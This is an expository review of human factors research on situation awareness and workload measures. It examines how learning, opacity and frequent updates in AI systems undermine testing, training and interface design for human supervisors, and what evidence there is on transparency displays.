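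Freezing a task might disturb it, and answering with blank screens might test memory more than awareness. In a 2021 review in *Human Factors*, Endsley found 11 studies that had checked for disturbance, and none found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on, asks one question at a time and records how long the answer takes. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM had such effects. People can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, which biases the sample towards easy moments. Endsley reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. These figures favour Endsley's own method, and they depend on judgements about which differences to expect.

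SAGAT takes a lot of preparation, and the questions for one job rarely suit another. It also cannot be used on an aircraft in flight, since nobody can freeze it. Many researchers use ratings instead. The most popular, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has people rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. It combines them as follows:

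awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot with SART totals of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. The score does not depend on whether the pilot knew where the aircraft was. SART also overlaps with workload, because demand is part of the score.

People are poor judges of their own situation awareness. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley compared self-ratings with scores from tests such as SAGAT and SPAM. Some studies found moderate correlations, but most found no significant relationship. Endsley suggests that the ratings reflect confidence and workload. This is plausible, because someone who has not noticed an aircraft has no reason to lower their rating. The result of the task can also affect the rating, as people whose run went well can think they understood more than they did.

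Military testers regularly have to choose how to measure situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that new systems often have to maintain or improve operators' awareness, but operational testing has no single standard measure of it. One programme may therefore pass a system because its operators feel well informed, while another tests their awareness with questions that have right answers.

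### Does awareness predict performance?

*Human factors and ergonomics* (Endsley and Sasangohar, 2025) cites Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies as strong evidence for the construct of situation awareness. It reports that 89% of the studies that used objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* to how Endsley calculated both figures. Endsley gave a paper a full point for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, no matter how many others were not. The average correlation left out every result that was not significant or close to it.

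The first rule favours papers that report many correlations. If each one has a probability *p* of reaching significance and they are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has about a 41% chance of reaching significance, so the paper has a 79% chance of at least one significant result and therefore a full point. If awareness has no relationship with performance, each test still has a 5% chance of reaching significance. A paper with three correlations then has a 14% chance of a full point, and a paper with ten has a 40% chance.

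Under the second rule, weak correlations from small studies could not lower the average. In a study of 24 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even marginally significant on Endsley's criterion. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of them not significant. Including all 241 lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.29. They kept some papers with doubtful statistics to make the comparison fair, so 0.29 is also an imperfect estimate.

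A broader search by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, had a similar result. It covered 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in awareness accounted for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the differences in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reports a moderate positive relationship.

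Endsley and Sasangohar reply that the low average pools results without regard to which aspects of awareness ought to affect which aspects of performance. They have a point, because a driver who knows where the cyclists are should have fewer collisions with them, but there is no reason to expect that driver to use less fuel. Averaging such pairs together will understate the real relationships. But a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing the results. Endsley's method selected them by statistical significance, so no weak result could count against the theory. Until someone specifies the pairs in advance and tests them, 0.26 is the safer figure. A designer who has improved operators' SAGAT scores should still check whether the operators' performance improved.

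De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, think the correlation between test scores and performance might approach 0.50 under ideal conditions, with many repeated trials. Even this would not show that the tests measure situation awareness as a distinct thing, because self-ratings of almost anything, including confidence, correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5. They also observe that the method seems to make little difference, and that a single question about one's own awareness predicts performance about as well as SAGAT. If such ratings mostly reflect confidence and still predict performance equally well, then predicting performance is not enough to show that either kind of test measures awareness.

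### Are these folk models?

In their 2004 paper "Human factors and folk models", Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms like situation awareness and complacency work like everyday explanations of behaviour. On their account, these terms swap one label for another instead of breaking behaviour into parts that someone could measure. The terms are also hard to refute, and people readily stretch them to situations that nobody has studied. For example, an investigator may write that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that they hit the hill, the explanation is circular.

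Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who had proposed the four-stage model of automation, defended workload and situation awareness as constructs in 2008. They argued that both are distinct from performance, since a person can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. Awareness can also be checked against the actual situation. The two constructs point to different remedies, because an overloaded operator needs less to do, while an operator who has missed something may need a better display. But they do affect each other. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task of inspecting sites with unmanned vehicles.

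This defence succeeded only in part, though Endsley and Sasangohar say it "thoroughly debunked" the critique. It answers the charge of circularity for experiments, because SAGAT measures what people know before anyone sees how the task turns out. It does not answer the charge for accident reports, because nobody measured the crew's awareness before the accident. It also could not settle how well awareness predicts performance. The best estimates of that came later and were low.

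Workload is harder to defend as an explanation, because specialists do not agree on what it is. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that Hart and Staveland defined it as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance, while Wickens defines it as the demand for mental resources relative to the supply. A cost has no upper limit, but under Wickens's definition a person is overloaded once demand exceeds supply. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, add that theorists distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, yet these are what people rate on the TLX. They see nothing wrong with asking people how demanding a task was, and object only to treating the answer as a measurement of a psychological entity.

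Matthews, De Winter and Hancock separate these issues using a distinction from the statistician David Hand. Some measurements represent a quantity that exists independently of the procedure, such as mass, while others are justified by predicting something useful, whether or not they reflect a single quantity. A TLX score is easier to justify in the second way. If crews with higher scores on one display later miss more alarms, the score is useful for choosing displays even if "workload" names several things. Each use needs its own evidence, however, and only four of ten attention tasks showed the expected relationship, which is weak initial support for using the score to predict individual performance.

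Hollnagel and Dekker criticised the field again in 2024, this time more broadly. They don't mention workload or awareness by name, but they object to describing people as if they were machines. A designer decides which inputs a machine will accept in each of its states, and the person must answer each display with one of those inputs. The designer therefore treats the person as a second machine with its own fixed rules. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that people's actual work differs from the work designers imagine. One of their examples is a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams using a new monitoring system in heart operations. Before each operation, the teams had to assign sensors to channels and call up a particular window so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the system never produced it without this work.

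The example matters for SAGAT because SAGAT's questions depend on an analyst's account of what the operator needs to know. Watching the teams set up the monitor would prompt an analyst to ask which sensor was on which channel, but working from the manual would not. The criticism is a good reason to base the questions on work as people actually do it, though it doesn't show that the answers are meaningless.

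### What the measures require of the machine

These methods measure people, but each also depends on the machine staying the same in some respect.

| Measure | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | The task is similar enough throughout a session for one set of ratings to describe it, and similar enough between sessions for old weights to apply |
| Second task | The main task makes the same demands each time, so that slower reactions can be put down to the design under test |
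| Physiological signals | The work resembles the work on which the researchers calibrated the signals |
| SAGAT | The experimenter can freeze the system and knows its true state, and the questions still fit the job |
| SART | The person has used the system; nothing else, because nobody checks the answers |

SAGAT requires the most because it is the only measure that compares a person's beliefs with the facts. Its projection questions are the most demanding, since the experimenter has to know what would have happened next. For two aircraft on steady courses, the experimenter can work this out with geometry. If an automatic controller will turn one of them within five minutes, the experimenter has to know the controller's rule or run a copy of the simulation past the freeze. Both methods assume that the controller will follow the same rule after the freeze as before it.

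## Which assumptions fail when the system changes its own behaviour

SAGAT's projection questions require an automatic controller to follow the same rule for about five minutes. A training course requires the machine's behaviour to stay the same for months, and a task analysis requires this for as long as the equipment is in use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews research needs for the US Air Force, finds that most work on specifying military decision aids assumes "deterministic algorithms that perform the same way for every use".

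That phrase conflates being deterministic with staying unchanged. HFE's methods rest on six assumptions about the machine and the tests people run on it. Learning, opacity and non-determinism do not all break the same ones.

### A full list of functions before use

Task analysis and function allocation both start from a list of what the machine will do. The analyst writes this list before the machine goes into service, and people have to do any work it leaves out.

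Suppose a maintenance scheduler puts repairs in order, and a planner postpones jobs whose spare parts have not arrived. If the scheduler has access to the stock records and learns from the planner's corrections, it will start postponing such jobs itself. Checking for parts was the planner's function, and it has passed to the scheduler without anyone deciding that it should. The planner may stop checking, and no document shows who is responsible if the scheduler gets it wrong. An agent that can write its own tools may also add functions that nobody had listed. A learning thermostat, by contrast, only turns the heating on and off, so its list of functions stays correct and only the estimate of how well it performs them goes out of date.

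Opacity makes the list incomplete even when the system's behaviour stays the same. A designer who cannot tell where a model will fail cannot list what people will have to do when it does. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) calls the result a latent functionality gap, and gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was inattentive. The designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car could not detect a distracted driver. Both gaps were in the original requirements, so they would have mattered even if the car never changed its behaviour. Non-determinism does not affect the list, since a scheduler that breaks ties at random still performs the same function.

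### The version tested and the version used

Suppose a hospital runs a twelve-week validation study of software that flags urgent X-rays, and the developer updates the model every two weeks. The study will cover six versions. If 60 radiologists take part at an even rate, ten will have used each version, and the average result may not describe any of them accurately. The hospital could get a clearer result by keeping the first version throughout, but by the end of the study the developer would have replaced that version ten weeks earlier.

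Usability tests and acceptance trials have the same problem. The US Department of Defense tests a system during development and again under operating conditions as it matures. The National Academies committee judged this reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI, and gave constant software updates as a major reason. That reason applies to any software with a fast release schedule, but retraining adds a further difficulty. It can alter every parameter at once, so nobody can tell from the change itself which old test results still hold. In a conventional program, a tester can often work out which parts depend on the changed code and repeat only those tests. The committee wants new tests with people after any "meaningful" software change, but acknowledges that the term still needs a definition.

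*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* asks medical researchers to state which version they tested, whether it changed during the trial, and whether the earlier studies that justified the trial used the same one. This works for periodic updates, but a system that learns in use changes without getting a new version number, and two wards that start with identical software on Monday may have different software by Friday. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* asks evaluators to specify an agent's memory configuration in advance, along with its model and prompt versions. That settles how the memory works, but evaluators cannot specify what the agent will have stored by week twelve.

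A frozen model remains the version that the testers approved, even if its workings are opaque or its outputs are random. Drift can still make the test results out of date. For example, a model trained on old images might label a building as a weapons facility when it is now a school.

### Independent trials and participants

An experiment that compares two displays normally assumes that nothing one participant does affects another. Because people improve with practice, experimenters also counterbalance the order. Half the participants use display A first and half use display B first, which spreads the benefit of practice evenly over both.

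If the machine learns from every session, the second participant uses a different machine from the first. Suppose four people take turns using a route planner with two equally good displays. As the planner learns, the time it saves increases quickly at first and then levels off.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
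| Display | A | B | B | A | A | B | B | A |
| Seconds saved by learning | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average saving is 30/4 = 7.5 seconds with display A and 35/4 = 8.75 seconds with display B. B looks 1.25 seconds better only because of when its sessions took place. If the saving had grown by the same amount each session, counterbalancing would have cancelled this bias exactly. More participants would dilute the bias, because the planner stops improving after the fourth session. But the planner would still carry what it learned with one display into sessions with the other, so neither set of results shows how the planner would behave if everyone used only that display.

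Shared learning can also make a study less precise than it looks. If the scores of *n* participants each have variance σ², and every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

When participants are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. With 20 participants and a ρ of only 0.1, the bracket is 2.9, so they provide about as much information as seven independent participants.

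Most of the work on this problem comes from digital health and online platforms. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) surveys systems that learn by trial and error while treating people. Many of them pool data, using everyone's history so far to choose each person's next treatment. This makes participants dependent on one another, so standard statistical methods, which assume independence, are generally invalid. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) aims for a correction that works even if the algorithm's model of its users is wrong. According to the survey, the corrections available so far cover only simple algorithms whose choices shift smoothly as data arrive, and they give wider margins of error. The survey also cites a case in which repeated runs of one algorithm in the same environment can diverge. Two laboratories could therefore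 start with identical systems, follow the same protocol and end up studying systems that behave differently.

Designers have good reasons to pool data anyway. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes Oralytics, whose algorithm had only 140 decisions per participant to learn from. Its designers expected participants to respond differently but still pooled their data. In 500 simulated repetitions, pooling gave slightly better oral care on average than learning from each person separately.

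Online companies have a version of this problem when they compare two recommendation algorithms, because each algorithm may train on data from the other's users. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) says this practice is pervasive in the industry, partly because people do not realise that it breaks the independence assumption. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

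An experimenter can restore independence by resetting the machine to the same saved state before each participant. The results then describe the machine's first hours with a new user, but provide little evidence about a machine that has already worked with 200 people. The problem is milder for an assistant that keeps separate notes on each user, because only trials with the same user affect each other. Opacity and non-determinism do not violate the independence assumption. A frozen model that gives random answers for unknown reasons is like noisy laboratory equipment, and more trials will reduce the noise.

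### A stable level of skill

Trainers usually teach people until they reach a performance standard, then certify them. Experimenters let participants practise until their scores level off, so that later differences come from the design under test. Both methods work only if the machine keeps behaving as it did during practice.

A software update does not change a radiologist's ability to read an X-ray, but it may make their knowledge of where the software tends to go wrong out of date. If it takes 200 cases to learn the software's weak spots and the radiologist sees 50 a week, learning them takes four weeks. If an update changes the weak spots every two weeks, the radiologist never has enough time to learn them.

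The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a machine that changed while the training did not. As Hollnagel and Dekker recount, the manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. New software, meant to smooth out the difference between the models, could take over and put the aircraft into a dive. Pilots and airlines did not know the software existed, and two aircraft crashed. The software did not learn, so the case is evidence about undisclosed changes in general. A learned system can also change while its controls stay the same, and if it learns in use, even the manufacturer may not know what to disclose.

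When the person and the machine both learn, it is also hard to tell which of them has improved. *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (2014) describes an experiment that tried to separate the two. Fifteen people played a game in which they wrote the 26 letters of the alphabet in random order, as quickly as they could while keeping them recognisable to the software. The software adapted to the player in one condition, and the researchers turned adaptation off in the other so that they could attribute any improvement to the player. Subtracting that improvement from the improvement with adaptation on gives only a rough estimate of the machine's share, because people may learn differently when the machine is also adjusting to them. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) found that evaluations tended to test the algorithm or the interface by itself, which misses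 this mutual adjustment.

Opacity slows training because trainees have to learn case by case how the system behaves. Non-determinism limits how accurately they can predict what it will do. Even with both, their skill can still level off if the system is not being updated.

### A fixed answer to what comes next

Prediction tasks ask people what an AI system will do, and like SAGAT's projection questions they need a known right answer. The National Academies list them among the ways to measure a person's mental model, or internal picture, of such a system. Hollnagel and Dekker's formal description of a machine shows where the answers come from. The machine has a set of internal states and two fixed rules:

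next state = λ(state, input)

next output = δ(state, input)

An experimenter who knows the current state, the input and both rules can work out the right answer.

A learning system can also fit this description if its state includes its parameters and stored notes. The learning procedure is then part of λ and does not change. So if the system is deterministic, "What will it do next?" still has a true answer, but that answer depends on everything the system has learned so far, possibly including what it learned from the participant a minute ago. An answer key written in March for one operator's assistant can be wrong by June, or wrong for a colleague's assistant. To find the answer by running a copy, an experimenter has to capture all the parameters and memory at the moment of the freeze.

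Non-determinism breaks this assumption even when the system does not learn. If a frozen model turns an aircraft left in 70% of runs and right in 30%, the correct answer is those two percentages. A controller who says "left" and then sees the aircraft turn right may have understood the system correctly. The experimenter can instead ask for a probability and compare it with the frequency over many runs. Opacity is less of an obstacle, because the experimenter can get the answer by running a copy of the model, even if nobody understands how the model produces it.

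### Findings that outlast the machine

Design guidelines are useful because they also apply to machines built later. The lumberjack meta-analysis pooled different systems so that its findings would apply to new ones too. Findings that are mostly about people, such as how attention fades during a quiet watch, have a good chance of holding for a new model, but findings about how well people perform with one particular machine are less likely to.

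Suppose the first version of a scan reader makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, 40 of them in dense tissue. The staff have learned to check dense tissue carefully, so they catch 90% of the errors there and 20% elsewhere. They catch 36 + 2 = 38 errors and miss 12. The next version makes 40 errors in 1,000 scans, 10 of them in dense tissue. With the same habits, the staff catch 9 + 6 = 15 errors and miss 25. The software makes fewer errors, but more than twice as many reach patients. A published finding that staff catch 76% of the software's errors would be correct for the old version, but they catch only 37.5% of the new version's errors.

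When designers replace a conventional system, they can usually list what they changed, and an analyst can use the list to argue which findings still apply. If the system is opaque, the analyst cannot make that argument, even if neither version changes in service. Careful experiments only partly help. The nursing review recommends that researchers who credit a benefit to one feature of an agent hold the underlying model, data, tools, prompts and interface constant as far as practicable. This shows what the feature did with that model, but the next model may not need the feature or may use it badly. If the system learns in use, the "successor" may be the same installation a month later. Non-determinism only adds noise to the comparison.

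### How much of this is new?

Most of these problems are older than learning automation. People learn during experiments, and teams gain and lose members. Workers also share tips, so nurses who try a new method may influence colleagues in the comparison group. Researchers can reduce this influence by assigning whole wards to one method, as online companies sometimes assign whole countries to one algorithm. Developers were already releasing software every few weeks about twenty years before the National Academies wrote their review.

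People's work also departed from analysts' task lists long before machines could learn. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that task analysis is useful only where a technical system tightly controls what people do. Elsewhere, workers have many ways to reach the same goal. Whoever writes an instruction considers one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once. Even nuclear operators modify their instructions, often sensibly given their workload. Civil servants can stage a strike by following all the rules.

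In 2000 David Woods and Sidney Dekker described a related difficulty, the "envisioned world" problem. Designers study today's work to build tomorrow's technology, but the technology will change that work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong. Nobody can watch controllers using an air traffic system that does not exist yet, so designers have to imagine it. Woods and Dekker warned that people imagine the future work in different ways, leave out a great deal, and can contradict what research has already found about such changes. They also tend to be too sure that the technology will have the effects they predict and no others.

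The same year, Rasmussen (2000), in *Human factors in a dynamic information society*, called for the profession to base its advice on models of how people adapt in complex, dynamic systems, rather than only responding to problems after they appear. *Trends in Human Factors Evaluation of Work Support Systems* applies similar reasoning to testing. When work keeps changing, workers need an overview of it more than a fixed procedure, and experts have to analyse its underlying structure as well as involving users and running trials. In 2013, *Ergonomics and sustainability* still described the field's foundations as "highly problematic" for dealing with complexity and emergence.

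This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the field's methods became inadequate only with AI. The abstract of *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel at the American society's annual meeting, states that traditional approaches "no longer" capture the complexity of work with AI. Rasmussen already doubted in 1997 that task analysis captured the complexity of work that didn't involve AI.

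Still, learning automation raises problems that these older arguments did not cover. In Woods and Dekker's problem, the technology eventually arrives, people adjust to it, and an analyst can study the result. A system that learns in use may respond to their adjustment by changing again, so the work may never settle long enough to study. An update can also change every copy of a machine overnight, whereas a workforce changes a few people at a time.

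Experiments are affected most, because they used to rely on the machine staying the same. If performance changed, the cause had to be the people or the conditions. A machine that learns can itself cause the change, and what it learns from one participant can alter how it behaves with the next.

### What fails for each kind of system

The table assumes a system with a defined job. Nobody can write a full list of functions for a general-purpose model whose users decide what to do with it, even if the model is frozen.

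| Assumption | Frozen model | Periodic updates | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of functions before use | Holds, but opacity can hide tasks left to people | Holds until a release changes the functions | Fails if the system can take over or add tasks |
| Version tested is version used | Holds, though drift can make results out of date | Fails at each release | Fails as soon as the system learns something relevant |
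| Independent trials and participants | Holds | Holds if the study fits between releases | Fails between participants if they share what the system learns; otherwise fails between one person's trials |
| Stable level of skill | Holds | Holds only if releases are far enough apart | Fails for knowledge of the system's habits |
| Fixed answer to what comes next | Holds if deterministic; otherwise the answer is a probability | As for a frozen model, until the next release | Fails; the answer depends on what the system has learned so far |
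| Findings carry over to the successor | Uncertain whenever the owner replaces the model | Uncertain at every release | Uncertain even for the same system later on |

The same product can belong in different columns depending on its settings. A chat assistant with its memory switched off changes only when the developer releases an update, so an experimenter can treat it as fixed for a short study. But the results may not apply to users who leave the memory on.

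## The view that the established concepts hold and need extending

Mica Endsley concludes from problems like these that the field should keep its concepts and extend them to cover change. In her view, AI is another kind of automation, aimed at perceiving and thinking, so people who supervise it will meet the difficulties that Bainbridge described. Learning adds new difficulties, but the concepts of situation awareness, workload and mental models can describe those too. An update may invalidate last month's test of what a radiologist knows about the software, for example, but the radiologist still needs to understand the software.

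The case for this view starts from the premise that human attention and memory do not depend on how engineers built the machine. Somebody with nothing to do soon stops watching closely, whether the controller uses hand-written rules or a trained network. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* argues that a new way of automating tasks does nothing to solve the old problems, because those problems come from the change in people's role.

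Early experience in clinics supports this view. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the British professional body, describes one case. Researchers at Google Health built a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, and on past cases it was about as accurate as specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it rejected many photographs for poor quality, although human readers could use them. Staff retook the photographs several times, which added to their workload and kept patients waiting. Anyone who had studied workload in those clinics could have found this problem without knowing how a neural network works.

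CIEHF's eight principles for healthcare AI are mostly familiar concepts: situation awareness, workload, automation bias (relying on a machine uncritically), explanation and trust, teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships between staff and patients, and ethics. The training principle is that staff need a baseline understanding of how the AI works and chances to practise their own skills. None of the eight refers to a system that changes, which is the kind of gap an extension would have to fill.

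### The automation conundrum

Endsley summarises the older research as the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more automated, and its automation more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over. "More automated" can mean that the automation covers more functions, is used for longer periods, operates at higher levels or handles longer sequences of tasks.

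The lumberjack effect concerns the degree of automation, whereas the conundrum also covers reliability. Suppose an operator supervises a machine for 1,500 hours a year. If the machine fails every 150 hours, the operator deals with about ten failures a year. If it fails every 15,000 hours, the operator sees about one failure every ten years and may never have practised on a real failure. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, uses "black swan" for a failure that the user has never experienced and does not expect.

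Even if the conundrum holds, better automation can still make a system safer overall. If a machine fails 100 times and people miss 30% of the failures, 30 get through, but if a better machine fails ten times and people miss 90%, only nine do. There is also less evidence on experienced crews than the conundrum's general wording suggests.

### Five ironies of AI

Endsley adds five ironies to Bainbridge's:

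1. AI is still not very intelligent. It does well on situations like those in its training data, but copes badly with new ones and lacks a model of cause and effect for predicting what will happen next.
2. As AI becomes more intelligent and adaptive, people find it harder to understand.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people get worse at making up for its shortcomings. They would normally watch more closely when they felt unsure of the situation, but they often don't realise how little they know.
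4. As AI becomes more intelligent, its limits and biases become harder to see, so people cannot tell when to use it. They also tend to start from its recommendation and look for information that agrees with it.
5. As AI communicates more naturally, people find it harder to judge whether to trust it. A fluent answer leaves out cues such as the source, the date and any conflicting data.

The irony about understanding matters most for automation that learns. A mental model helps a person attend to relevant information, combine and interpret it, and predict what will happen. A ferry officer who knows that the automatic navigator often misses kayaks in rain will look for kayaks when it starts to rain. The officer will also know that a clear screen in that weather does not rule out a kayak, and can expect the ferry to hold its course towards one it has not detected.

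Such a mental model is harder to build and maintain when the system learns. Because a trained network is opaque, the officer has to learn how it behaves from experience, and often reaches the wrong conclusions. If the navigator then changes without the officer noticing, all three uses of the model go wrong together. Endsley cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and that these are hard to correct. If the system kept changing, they would need correcting repeatedly.

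Endsley's wording combines two causes, since intelligence mainly makes a system opaque while adaptation makes it change. A system that adapts to its user can even become easier to predict, as when a thermostat learns its owner's schedule. Endsley supports the point about change with reasoning from mental models and earlier reviews, but cites no experiment that varied how much a system adapted and measured how well people understood it. The irony is therefore a plausible prediction that still needs testing.

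### What the supervisor needs to know

The National Academies committee shows how the established concepts might be extended to cover change. In older systems, the division of work between person and machine rarely changed, so it could be part of a fairly stable mental model. If the roles shift during work, people have to keep track of them as part of situation awareness. The same reasoning applies to a learning system's abilities. An officer used to learn in training what the navigator could handle, but now has to check its current abilities, just as they check the ferry's speed.

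Endsley divides the awareness a supervisor needs into three kinds, all of which a display should support. Taskwork awareness covers the world and the system under control, agent awareness covers the AI itself, and teamwork awareness covers how the person and the AI coordinate their work.

Transparency, in this sense, helps people while they are using a system. Explanation gives the reasons for the system's behaviour, usually before or after the work. Wickens recommends teaching people before use how the automation works and under what conditions it could fail. Explanations can also follow a decision, for example in a debriefing. According to the National Academies committee, explanations mainly improve people's mental models for next time, whereas someone who must act in seconds depends on the display.

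Specialists disagree about when people should get information about a system that learns. Endsley thinks that learning increases the need for live displays, because they can show changes that people have not kept up with. Others, including Miller (2021), whom the committee cites, argue that people in demanding military work will be too busy to assess an AI while they work, so the information should go into training, briefings and reviews afterwards. The committee left the matter open and asked for research on what information people need and when.

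Training also has to be repeated. In *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), a talk to the American society, Endsley noted that learned systems may change daily, weekly or monthly, so designers "can't just train once and be done". The 2023 paper calls for refresher training on changes in the AI's capabilities, as well as practice at the manual task. Wickens adds that trainees should experience a failure during training, so that their first does not come in service. The same principle suggests letting people practise on the new version's failures after an update, instead of only reading about them.

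Endsley's other remedies include labelling AI output, documenting biases, giving people the means to take corrective action in time, and testing changes with users before each deployment.

### A display for a system that has just changed

Suppose the ferry's navigator used to hand control to the officer when more than two ships were nearby. Last night's update lets it handle up to five. Retraining also reduced the number of kayaks it detects in rain from 19 out of 20 to 16. This morning it is raining and there are three ships nearby.

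| Awareness of | What the display should show | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The task | What the AI has detected, how it interprets this and what it expects next, with sources and confidence | Three ships with their predicted paths and the sensor that detected each; shading where rain blurs the camera's view |
| The AI | Its mode, how well it is performing, what it can handle now and soon, and its next action | "Ships: up to 5 (was 2)"; "Kayaks in rain: finds 16 in 20 (was 19)"; a right turn in 40 seconds |
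| The teamwork | Current goals and who is doing what | "Navigator: avoiding ships. Officer: watching for kayaks. No handover at third ship." |

The note about the handover is the easiest to leave out. The officer could take silence from the old version to mean that at most two ships were nearby, but when the new version is silent there may be five. An officer who used the handover as a cue to look up has lost that cue, although every control looks the same.

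The display should also show how the current version differs from the one this officer last used, since somebody returning from leave may have missed three updates. The reasons for the changes won't fit on the display and belong in a briefing before the shift, ideally with a simulator session in which the navigator fails to detect a kayak.

Somebody also has to produce the figures. For a periodic update, they could come from the developer's tests before release. If the navigator learns in use, nobody has tested today's version, so it would have to estimate its own abilities. That estimate could be wrong in exactly the unfamiliar conditions where the officer needs it. Endsley hopes that AI will develop enough awareness of its limits to ask for help, but the committee wants particular attention paid to displays for systems that cannot recognise their limits. One partial solution is to show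 the raw data, which Wickens counts as a form of transparency. The officer can then check the camera picture without relying on the navigator's estimate of its own abilities. Displays that depend on the figures therefore suit periodic updates better than learning in use.

### Does transparency help?

Endsley cites two large reviews as showing significant benefits from transparency, and calls both meta-analyses. One is a survey of 15 studies in a 2022 textbook by Wickens and colleagues. According to Wickens, 12 of the studies found that transparency reduced the ill effects of automation failures, sometimes to nothing, and none found that it increased them. This count shows how many studies found a benefit, but not how large the benefits were.

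The other is a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). The search produced 1,714 results, of which 17 experiments met the review's criteria. Nine of these measured situation awareness, which either improved or did not change. Workload rose in only two. The review found an overall trend in favour of transparency, but participants in 12 of the experiments were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The choice of measure also mattered, since one experiment found a benefit with SAGAT but none with SART.

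Some of the most relevant evidence in that review comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster and felt that their workload was lower. In the third experiment, separate displays for automation that ran the whole plant brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the process. AI that carries out a whole job resembles the plant-wide automation more than the component controls.

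Meta-analyses, which pool results from different studies, also disagree. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports effect sizes from a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Effect sizes put results from different experiments on a common scale.

| Effect of transparency on | Routine tasks | Recovery from automation failure |
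|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much when it failed, which is when a supervisor matters most. People also came to depend on the automation more in those cases, which is worrying if it was wrong. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The choice of studies and measures may explain the difference.

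A US Army study poses a more direct challenge. Vogl and colleagues had 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, do four cockpit-like tasks at once in a simple simulation. When a model of their workload predicted an overload, the automation took over a task or offered to. The researchers expected displays of the automation's state and reasons to lower workload and improve awareness. Instead, workload rose, and the aviators understood and predicted the situation better with the less informative display. The team recommends the less informative display as the default, with further information on demand.

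This result supports those who would move explanations out of the busiest moments. But the automation followed fixed thresholds, so the aviators could learn how it behaved without reading about it on every run. The extra information might have helped more than it hindered if the thresholds had changed between sessions, but the experiment did not test this.

Other recent trials are more favourable. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), higher transparency improved how accurately and quickly people used an automated adviser and reduced their perceived workload. Feedback meant to adjust their trust did not improve accuracy. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested the effects of extra information and recommendations separately. Participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions, and extra information significantly improved their choices only when the system also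 recommended a vehicle. The recommendations made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. Designers therefore cannot assume that showing more information will preserve people's own judgement.

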